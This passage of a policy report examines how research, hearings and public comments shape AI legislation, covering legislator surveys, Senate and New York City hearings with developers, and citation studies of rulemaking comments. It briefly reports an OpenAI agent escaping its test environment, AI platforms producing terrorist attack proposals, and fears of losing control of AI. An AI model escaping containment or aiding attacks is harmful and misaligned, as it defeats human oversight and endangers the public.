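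Research can sometimes change what legislators do, as well as what they pay attention to. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly chose which members of a state legislature received research on pending proposals. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that these briefings led legislators to cosponsor more of the bills they covered, and also changed the behaviour of their office mates. Cosponsoring is a public commitment, though it carries less political risk than voting against the party. The same article describes work by the political scientist Christian Fong, which found that when members of Congress joined a new committee in the middle of a term, their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Persuading one well-placed committee member may therefore win other votes too, although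 neither finding concerns a frontier AI bill that large companies were fighting.

Policymakers now also get some of their information from AI models. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, in which 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Officials may therefore use information from developers' products when deciding how to regulate those developers.

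### Where the parties agreed in 2021

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed the email experiment in *How New Issues Become Polarized* with a survey of state legislators. They invited 7,355 legislators and received responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Most respondents wanted some regulation. Asked to choose, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on how governments should regulate and on particular uses of AI.

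| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of AI in policing outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

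The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so a gap between the parties of less than roughly 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement over policing and weapons than of agreement over privacy. The legislators who chose to answer were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

### Four triggers of partisan conflict

Jacobson and colleagues then asked why some AI bills divided the parties and others did not. They studied the hearings, debates and votes behind five measures that became law between 2019 and 2022.

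| Law | What it did | Republican legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the documents behind algorithms that assess defendants before trial | All in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get applicants' consent before AI analysed their video interviews | Broadly in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group against |
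| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test for discrimination in their use of algorithms and data | United against |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted the use of facial recognition by police and public schools | Divided |

They propose four triggers of partisan conflict. One is how legislators define the problem. Parties have settled positions on racial discrimination but not on new worries, such as algorithms that nobody can inspect. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers argued that cash bail, which the algorithms could replace, was the real source of unfairness. The Republican sponsor then dropped the bias requirement and emphasised transparency. The bill had narrowly passed its committee, but the amended version passed the legislature unanimously.

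The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In Illinois, a Republican legislator supported the 2019 bill because it only required employers to inform applicants. The 2021 amendment added only a reporting duty with no enforcement provisions, but some Republicans considered it an unacceptable burden on small businesses. The amendment also brought race into the debate, so the policy tool may not have been the only cause of the division.

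Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on weak rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step towards stricter regulation, while Republicans may accept it to prevent stricter regulation. The same could happen with frontier AI laws, since a legislator who votes to make developers publish safety frameworks may still oppose mandatory audits.

Partisan division also depends on which groups take part in the debate. In the 2021 survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups that policymakers should listen to. When Colorado debated its insurance law, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or sought major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics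 supported the facial recognition bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Several Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for the facial recognition bill.

Business influence can also make Republicans more willing to regulate when AI threatens an allied industry. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft Idaho's bill. Its members stood to lose business if courts used algorithms to release more defendants without bail. This fits the prediction that parties follow their allied groups.

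The last trigger is the policy area to which legislators attach a bill. An established area such as policing has interest groups and party positions. Jacobson and colleagues call a sponsor's effort to place a new issue in a more favourable area "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it less like an ordinary dispute over crime. In Idaho, a civil liberties group told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The example turned a criminal justice question into one about how government uses technology, and it interested legislators who had been sceptical.

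The four triggers are hard to separate because they often change together. Colorado's two laws differed in the problem they addressed, the witnesses and the policy area, so comparing them cannot show which difference won Republican support. The facial recognition law was the tougher one, which suggests that a strong policy tool does not always divide the parties. Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that became law, and the triggers may have had their greatest effect on bills that failed. None of the five laws regulated the training or release of frontier models.

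### Surveys since ChatGPT

Local politicians became more supportive of AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. Support for specific policies did not change significantly.

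Democrats and Republicans in this survey expected fairly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do. Showing a Republican official that AI is risky may therefore do little to win support for a particular rule. More than half of the officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that only 23% of the just over 100 British MPs YouGov surveyed in 2023 thought they understood AI's implications. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that 7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour members were confident in UK regulators' expertise.

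Congressional aides, who do much of the work of drafting bills, also favour regulation. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 77% of Republican aides and 96% of Democratic aides said they would look first to government, rather than private industry, to regulate AI. HillFaith gives no sample size, and offering only two answers may exaggerate support. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides surveyed by the same pollster preferred a combination of federal and state regulation. Another HillFaith article reports that 37% supported federal regulation alone, the Trump administration's approach.

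State legislators have their own reasons to resist preemption. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous March 2026 poll in which 40% of Republican respondents wanted the states to regulate AI and 28% preferred the federal government. Among Democrats, 73% preferred federal regulation and 7% chose the states. Only 40 legislators replied, and the percentages imply that about 25 were Republicans, so the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation were probably two people.

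The parties look further apart in Congress. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (2026), the journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party's members took the other party's more common view. Mathur acknowledges that the method was subjective. It also measured attitudes to AI as a whole, so comparing it with the earlier surveys can't show how much the parties have moved apart. But members describe a change. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of the earlier bipartisanship had "ground to a halt", and partly blamed President Trump's initial hands-off approach.

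### From opinions to laws

Experiments and surveys can show what catches a legislator's attention and what legislators say they believe, but not how a chamber decides when leaders control the schedule and members worry about donors or a primary challenge. A legislator faces few of those pressures when opening an email or answering an anonymous poll.

Public statements can also be tactical. After Mathur emailed members of Congress about their classifications, staff for several Democrats objected to the word "critical", and about a dozen Democrats moved to the "mixed" category. The offices may have been describing the members' views more accurately or trying to avoid looking hostile to a wealthy industry. Neither label predicts how those members would vote on a particular bill.

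Even strong public support may not lead to a law. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that by December 2025 more than 100 British politicians, including members of the House of Lords and the devolved parliaments, supported a campaign by the nonprofit ControlAI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. But it is a private member's bill without the government's backing, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

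*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, an analysis of US state legislation, found that AI bills were significantly more likely to pass when their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more cosponsors also did better. These are correlations, and well-connected legislators may choose to sponsor bills that would have passed anyway. Still, they suggest that surveys of legislators' views on AI should account for which legislators have the power to pass a bill.

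## What hearing records show

Unlike surveys, in which legislators answer researchers in confidence, hearings record what legislators and developers say to each other in public, often when a bill is pending or a member is considering writing one. Congress has questioned the heads of frontier AI developers since 2023, so researchers can now check who got to speak, what they asked for and whether later bills contained it.

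### How a committee arranges a hearing

Witnesses can testify before a Senate committee only if they are invited. Committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who share the same view. They also choose the order in which witnesses speak, so they can put a critic straight after an executive, for example, or place a celebrity where the press will take notice.

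The two parties usually settle the witness list informally, and the majority normally picks most of the names. If talks fail, a House rule dating from 1971 lets the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing, provided that most of its committee members ask before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a "backstop" that members rarely invoke. Even when they do, the majority judges which testimony is relevant, decides whether the witnesses appear alone or as a panel, and chooses the date and place, so critics may testify on a day when few reporters come.

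Most people invited to testify accept because they want to publicise their views. A committee can subpoena those who refuse. Some committees need a majority vote to do so, while others leave the decision to the chair and the senior minority member.

Senate witnesses must normally submit written testimony at least a day in advance and usually read out a shorter version. Members then ask questions, and in the House each member generally gets five minutes. Some House chairs call on members by seniority and others by order of arrival, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*. Staff often draft the questions, so a sharp question may reflect a member's staff more than the member.

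The printed record of a hearing can be much fuller than the televised session. It may include written statements, answers to follow-up questions, and letters from people who never appeared (Heitshusen, 2026, *Senate Committee Hearings*). A company's lawyers can check written answers before the company submits them, so these answers may be more precise than spoken ones, but also more guarded.

### How a hearing could affect policy

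Congressional committees hold hearings to consider legislation, oversee agencies, investigate wrongdoing or examine the president's nominees. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that a committee does not have to base a bill on testimony, or approve any bill after a hearing. A committee can also hold a hearing before anyone has written a bill.

Hearings can still matter in four ways. They may inform members who have had little time to study AI. They may frame the problem, since members will ask a panel of chip executives about China and a panel of parents about children. They put promises on record, which journalists and opponents can quote if a company later changes its position. They can also signal senators' complaints to agencies and companies. An agency that depends on Congress for its budget may then open an inquiry, and a company may change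 a practice in the hope of avoiding a law.

Hearing transcripts record promises, but evidence that a member learned something has to come from what the member did afterwards. A company that changes its policy after a hearing may not explain why.

### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, classified the 21 witnesses by affiliation and analysed 15 hours of testimony. The table groups the witnesses by the categories in Leach's appendix.

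| Hearing | At a technology company | Partly or formerly in the industry | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 2 (OpenAI, IBM) | 1 | 0 |
| Principles for regulation | 1 (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 |
| Legislating on AI | 2 (Nvidia, Microsoft) | 0 | 1 |
| The future of journalism | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Election deepfakes | 3 (smaller AI companies) | 0 | 1 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 8 |

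Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but this count does not match the appendix. By the appendix's categories, 8 of the 21 witnesses (38%) worked only in the industry. Including the five who had left the industry or combined it with other work raises the share to 62%, but several of those five were critics, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to warn senators about it.

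The list supports a narrower complaint, that some interests were unrepresented. It includes three media industry representatives but nobody from a trade union or civil rights organisation.

Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes to find the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. The approach draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power includes the ability to shape what people believe their interests are. Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up.

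One belief expressed at the hearings was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that current systems could not do so. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, left out this caveat when he later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. People outside AI companies also expected large benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI's dangers, valued success in building human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

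Some speakers at the hearings also said that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said a pause in development would not happen, although some experts had called for one. Two of them, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, testified at the same hearing.

Witnesses and senators also treated AI as a contest between nations, in which American companies would promote American values. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-led approach to regulation. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

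In Leach's account, these beliefs made some remedies look reasonable and others hardly worth discussing. If the benefits are vast, present harms seem acceptable. If nobody can stop AI, there is little point in debating limits on its development. And if the country is in a race, strict rules seem to help China. Christina Montgomery of IBM accordingly proposed "precision regulation", rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. AI's environmental harms got little serious attention, and so did proposals to slow development or reduce the power of the largest companies.

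Leach's evidence that the assumptions were present is stronger than the evidence that industry introduced them. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, four months before Dally did. Senators could have picked up such ideas from the press, their own staff or private meetings. Leach also searched for dominant assumptions and presents representative quotations rather than counts, so readers cannot tell how often witnesses challenged the assumptions.

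Some senators also believed that the AI industry would grow anyway, but saw this as a reason to regulate it. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. At the first hearing, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, which is hard to describe as asking government to keep out. Stigler's argument that industries seek licensing to limit competition explains the proposal better.

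Leach's broader claim has a precedent in privacy regulation. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who examined more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives described privacy as users' control over their own data. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces privacy rules, often deferred to industry practices in its guidance. Several years of repetition followed by similar thinking at an agency are stronger evidence than six hearings alone, though the agency may also have had its own reasons.

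### Party differences in 2023

The Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) covered more hearings in less depth. The Chamber is a policy coalition that represents technology companies, though it says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. The Chamber used an AI model to sort testimony from 28 congressional hearings by topic. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and jobs.

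These differences are compatible with Leach's findings, because people can share an assumption and still worry about different things. For example, both parties may believe that AI will be hugely valuable but disagree about who might lose from it. The differences also fit what Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures.

The Chamber also reported that lawmakers began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it examining specific harms in each sector. Many technology companies preferred the second approach, so the coalition had reason to welcome this trend. The shift, which did not last, may also reflect which committees held hearings later in the year, since a health committee will talk about AI in medicine whatever its members think of a new agency.

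### Congressional hearings since 2025

Witness lists from 2025 show how much the choice of witnesses depends on the chair, even within the same party. On May 8, the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing on how to win the AI race. Its four witnesses were all company executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the computing provider CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In September, a Judiciary subcommittee under Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on the harm chatbots do. Its five witnesses were three parents, a psychologist and a representative of a children's advocacy group.

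Some witnesses testify repeatedly. A scholar at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings between April and June 2025. The hearings covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek, state and federal regulation, and the government's own use of AI. At the second hearing, the other witnesses came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. No frontier developer testified there, so counting only developers' employees would miss that three of the four witnesses represented business or favoured light regulation.

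These hearings are too few to show a trend, but the mood in Congress was harsher by late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that members "laid into" Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at several hearings in the first week of December.

The people who choose the witnesses are also about to change. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will retake Congress in January 2027 and see the rapid growth of AI as a reason to act. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was already preparing hearings in November, after government investigators found that the four most-used AI platforms would all produce proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States. A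 new chair can invite different witnesses immediately, long before a new majority can pass a law.

### New York City questions the developers

City legislators can hold hearings too. On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned four developers at what CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* called a rare hearing of the full council. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, listed the companies' representatives:

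- Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities
- Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations
- Shane Cahill, who directs AI policy and legislation at Meta
- Alice Friend, who directs policy on AI and emerging technology at Google.

The list also included three former employees: Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena, but the Council did not expect it to send anyone.

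The former employees described a reckless culture, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in human extinction. The company representatives emphasised AI's benefits and their commitment to safety, and were open to some of the Council's suggestions.

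Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dwyer did not know the figure and did not think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer also said developers should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

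Dwyer's second point may prove more useful to regulators than the headline the exchange produced, because it gives them a standard to hold OpenAI to. The standard will have little force, though, until someone defines an "extremely strong case" and decides who should judge it. KLVI's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026) adds that the companies could not guarantee that their systems would always obey safeguards, or that they would accept legal responsibility for harm. A refusal to promise something can be as informative as a promise, because it shows legislators what a company is unlikely to do voluntarily.

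News reports covered only a small part of the day. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive, records 106 speakers and 830 turns of speech over 10 hours and 8 minutes. The seven current and former employees made up about 7% of the speakers. The archive also gives each person's speaking time, so researchers can check whether the companies' share of the speaking time was larger than their share of the speakers.

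In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), the DSA Tech Action Working Group, made up of local members of the Democratic Socialists of America, still objected that the Council's speaker had given developers "the spotlight" on how to regulate their own technology. The group wanted more attention to facial recognition, electricity bills and other present harms, much as Leach did for the Senate. It also urged supporters to testify in large numbers. Members of the public can register to speak at a Council hearing but not at a Senate one.

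### Two proposals that came up in testimony

The proposal to license frontier models moved from testimony into bills. Altman suggested a licensing agency in May 2023. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley, the two senior members of the subcommittee that heard him, published a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent body. Two years later they introduced a bill to keep advanced models off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. According to Hashim and colleagues, three frontier AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release.

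The sequence is consistent with testimony shaping later law, but it does not show that Altman's testimony caused any of these proposals. Academics had suggested licensing before the hearing, and industries such as aviation and medicine already provided examples. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing scheme as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests a more recent source. Altman had also changed position by then. At the Senate Commerce hearing in May 2025, he opposed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Senators who were simply following OpenAI's lead would have had reason to drop the idea then.

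A proposal to stop states from regulating AI fared worse, though it had more support from those running the hearings. On April 8, 2025, the R Street witness called for a moratorium on state AI rules or a federal law overriding them. In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. The witness then argued for a moratorium before one of that committee's subcommittees on May 21, and the House passed the bill the next day. The Senate removed the moratorium in July. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals from December 2026, including a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

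The May hearing cannot have produced the moratorium, because the committee had already written it. The testimony there gave supporters arguments for a decision they had already made. R Street testified in April, before the committee wrote the text, but it was one of many groups that wanted Congress to restrain the states.

### The case that hearings are theatre

Much in this record supports the sceptics. Staff write many of the questions, chairs choose most of the witnesses, and memorable insults attract coverage. Congress held at least 28 hearings on AI in 2023 but still had no law aimed at frontier developers three years later. Much of the bargaining also happens outside hearings, so it would not appear in their transcripts. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported in September on bipartisan talks over a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee,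 with OpenAI the most supportive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reported in July that the two executives were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, days after an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment.

Even a staged hearing can have consequences. Altman's call for licensing in 2023 made it harder to portray licensing as an idea that only opponents of the industry could support, and it let critics point out his reversal two years later. Such effects may take several years and a change of majority to influence legislation, so the absence of a law soon after a hearing is weak evidence that the hearing did nothing.

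A more serious problem for the claim that hearings set the terms of later law is that chairs tend to invite people whose views they already find useful. A bill may therefore resemble the testimony because the same legislator chose the witnesses and wrote the bill. Even careful coding of the transcripts cannot distinguish this from persuasion, or show which proposals members would have considered if other people had testified.

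Dated drafts and interviews with committee staff could help show where a bill's wording came from. New York City is an unusually good place to test this because the Council introduced a slate of AI bills before the hearing. KLVI reports that ten AI bills are before the Council, including proposals to require third-party approval of AI systems and to give whistleblowers a share of fines. Researchers could compare any later amendments with the hearing transcript and with the written testimony that the Council accepted for 72 hours afterwards.

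## Research evidence in public comments and committee documents

Witnesses, committee staff and people who comment on proposed rules often cite their sources in writing. Researchers have counted these citations to see what research reaches officials and who supplies it. It is harder to find out whether the research changes anything, and most of the evidence on this comes from older fields such as environmental regulation.

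### Science in congressional documents

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, all dating from 2021 or earlier. The share of these documents citing at least one scientific paper rose from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020.

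Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained on average 196 more citations to science in the next two-year Congress. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

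The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the papers appeared in documents from both sides. Furnas and colleagues would expect 12 to 13% if citations had nothing to do with party. The gap remained when they compared documents on the same subject. For example, a left-of-centre and a right-of-centre report on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. The left-of-centre report cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects different groups, while the right-of-centre report cited almost only research on jobs.

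Trust may explain part of the difference. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96% of Democrats but only 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Furnas and colleagues also suggest that scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may study questions that interest the left more than the right.

The study counts every citation in a committee document as the controlling party's, even if the other party's witness supplied it, so it may make the parties look more alike than they are. The citations also cannot show that any member of Congress read the papers, since hearing documents consist mainly of transcripts and witness statements.

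Northwestern University's follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, reports that 6.7% of papers were cited by both parties. Nearly 70% of these were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 55% of the papers that only one party cited. Papers cited by both parties were more common in economics and healthcare than in work on climate, race or gender. Research on AI and productivity may therefore reach both parties more easily than research on algorithmic discrimination, though neither study looked at AI separately.

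### What commenters on AI cite

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that people send to federal agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and selected 40 dockets (each the file for one proposed rule or request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket had to concern AI closely and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The search returned 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as near-identical letters from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664.

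They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, and tested it on comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. They then used software rules and academic databases to sort most of the citations by type. A second model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web for the remaining 2,714. They kept only its high-confidence answers, about half, and checked 623 of those by hand, finding that all but three were correct.

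The result was 26,540 citations. Websites made up 54%, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. The table's first column of figures gives the estimated number of citations in a comment of typical length, and the other two compare each group with businesses.

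| Commenter | Citations per comment | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times* | 3.3 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | 2.8 times* |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times | 1.2 times* |

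*The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

Businesses supplied less documented evidence than every group except individuals. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and they describe those calls as a potential delay tactic. But their business category covers companies of every kind, so the companies that call for more evidence may not be the ones that cite little of it.

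Counting only companies also understates the evidence industry supplies. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited far more legal and government sources than the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies draw on their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. But the associations cited no more research than the companies, so including them would not close the gap with universities.

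Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A developer can describe its own safety test results without citing anything, and an agency may find those results more useful than ten links to news articles. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues' method for sorting organisations into types was also right for only 84% of a test sample, though such errors would usually understate the differences between groups rather than create them.

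### Self-citation, advocates and brokers

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, because an earlier study had found this among food companies commenting on public health. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

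About 40% of the research papers that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict their statement at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own papers, 64% were preprints, which researchers post before peer review, compared with 39% for universities. This is weak evidence of poor quality, since AI researchers routinely post preprints and commenters of all types cite them. Preprints made up 42% of all the research citations.

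Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using two terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to support a particular policy, which narrows an official's choices. An "honest broker" presents evidence that keeps a wider range of choices open. They class businesses as issue advocates because businesses cited little and relied mostly on websites. They class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cited every type of source at two to three times the rate of businesses. Universities and government bodies come closer to a third role, the "science arbiter", who answers factual questions.

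The label for civil society organisations is doubtful because a campaign group can cite many varied sources that all support the ban it wants. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment supports, and that the roles may belong to particular organisations rather than whole sectors. A better test would be whether commenters cite research that counts against their own position.

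### Information capture

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described another way that evidence can distort regulation. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines information capture as the use of excessive information, and of the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulatory decision. It works in several steps:

1. The law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule but sets no limit on how much anyone can submit.
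2. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Companies therefore have reason to raise every objection they can, and the agency has reason to answer each one at length.
3. Groups with less money and expertise cannot keep up, and some stop taking part.
4. The agency then hears mainly from one side, and overstretched officials may give way on some points.

Wagner calls the lack of limits "filter failure". It can happen even if officials are neither corrupt nor sympathetic to industry and companies do not intend it. Other writers use the term more loosely to mean officials' dependence on research that industry supplies.

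The AI data are evidence against the looser version, at least for written comments, since businesses supplied less research than universities, government bodies and civil society organisations did. They hardly test Wagner's version, which concerns the total volume of material, because comparing comments of equal length leaves out much of that volume. Wagner also includes phone calls, meetings, petitions and lawsuits, which a count of citations leaves out. Many of the dockets have not led to a binding rule, so companies had less reason to build a record for court. Researchers could test Wagner's version on the first binding federal rule for frontier developers by measuring how much each side submits and when the smaller groups drop out.

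### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied but could not measure its influence, because so few of the dockets had produced regulation. Studies of other subjects give some idea of how much influence to expect. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, notes that the public has a legal right to take part in rulemaking but not to influence the result.

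The best-known evidence of business influence comes from Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covered about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. The study started from comments that agencies chose to cite, so it does not show that a third of all comments succeed.

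*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) matched comments on EPA rules to 12,243 individual duties within those rules, such as a deadline or an exemption, and compared the proposed and final texts. The agency revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the others. Among duties within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Commenters may therefore be drawn to rules that the agency would have revised heavily anyway, rather than causing the revisions. Most revisions were to duties that no commenter had addressed, and the agency was no more likely to revise duties that commenters opposed than duties they supported.

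These results may differ from Yackee and Yackee's because the rules attracted different amounts of attention. The rules Yackee and Yackee studied drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, while Fan and Yao analysed nearly 2,000 per rule. Business influence on obscure rules would fit Culpepper's theory that companies do best when few voters are watching. But the studies also differ in period, agencies and method.

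Small requests seem to succeed more often than large ones. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Mass campaigns do even worse. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the Flood* that the EPA acknowledged such campaigns but did not change the substance of its rules in response.

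Few studies separate the research in a comment from its other arguments. In *Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Costa, Desmarais and Hird examined whether the EPA changed the research it cited in its analysis of a major air pollution rule after receiving comments. Fan and Yao report that Costa and colleagues found some types of commenters had more influence than others.

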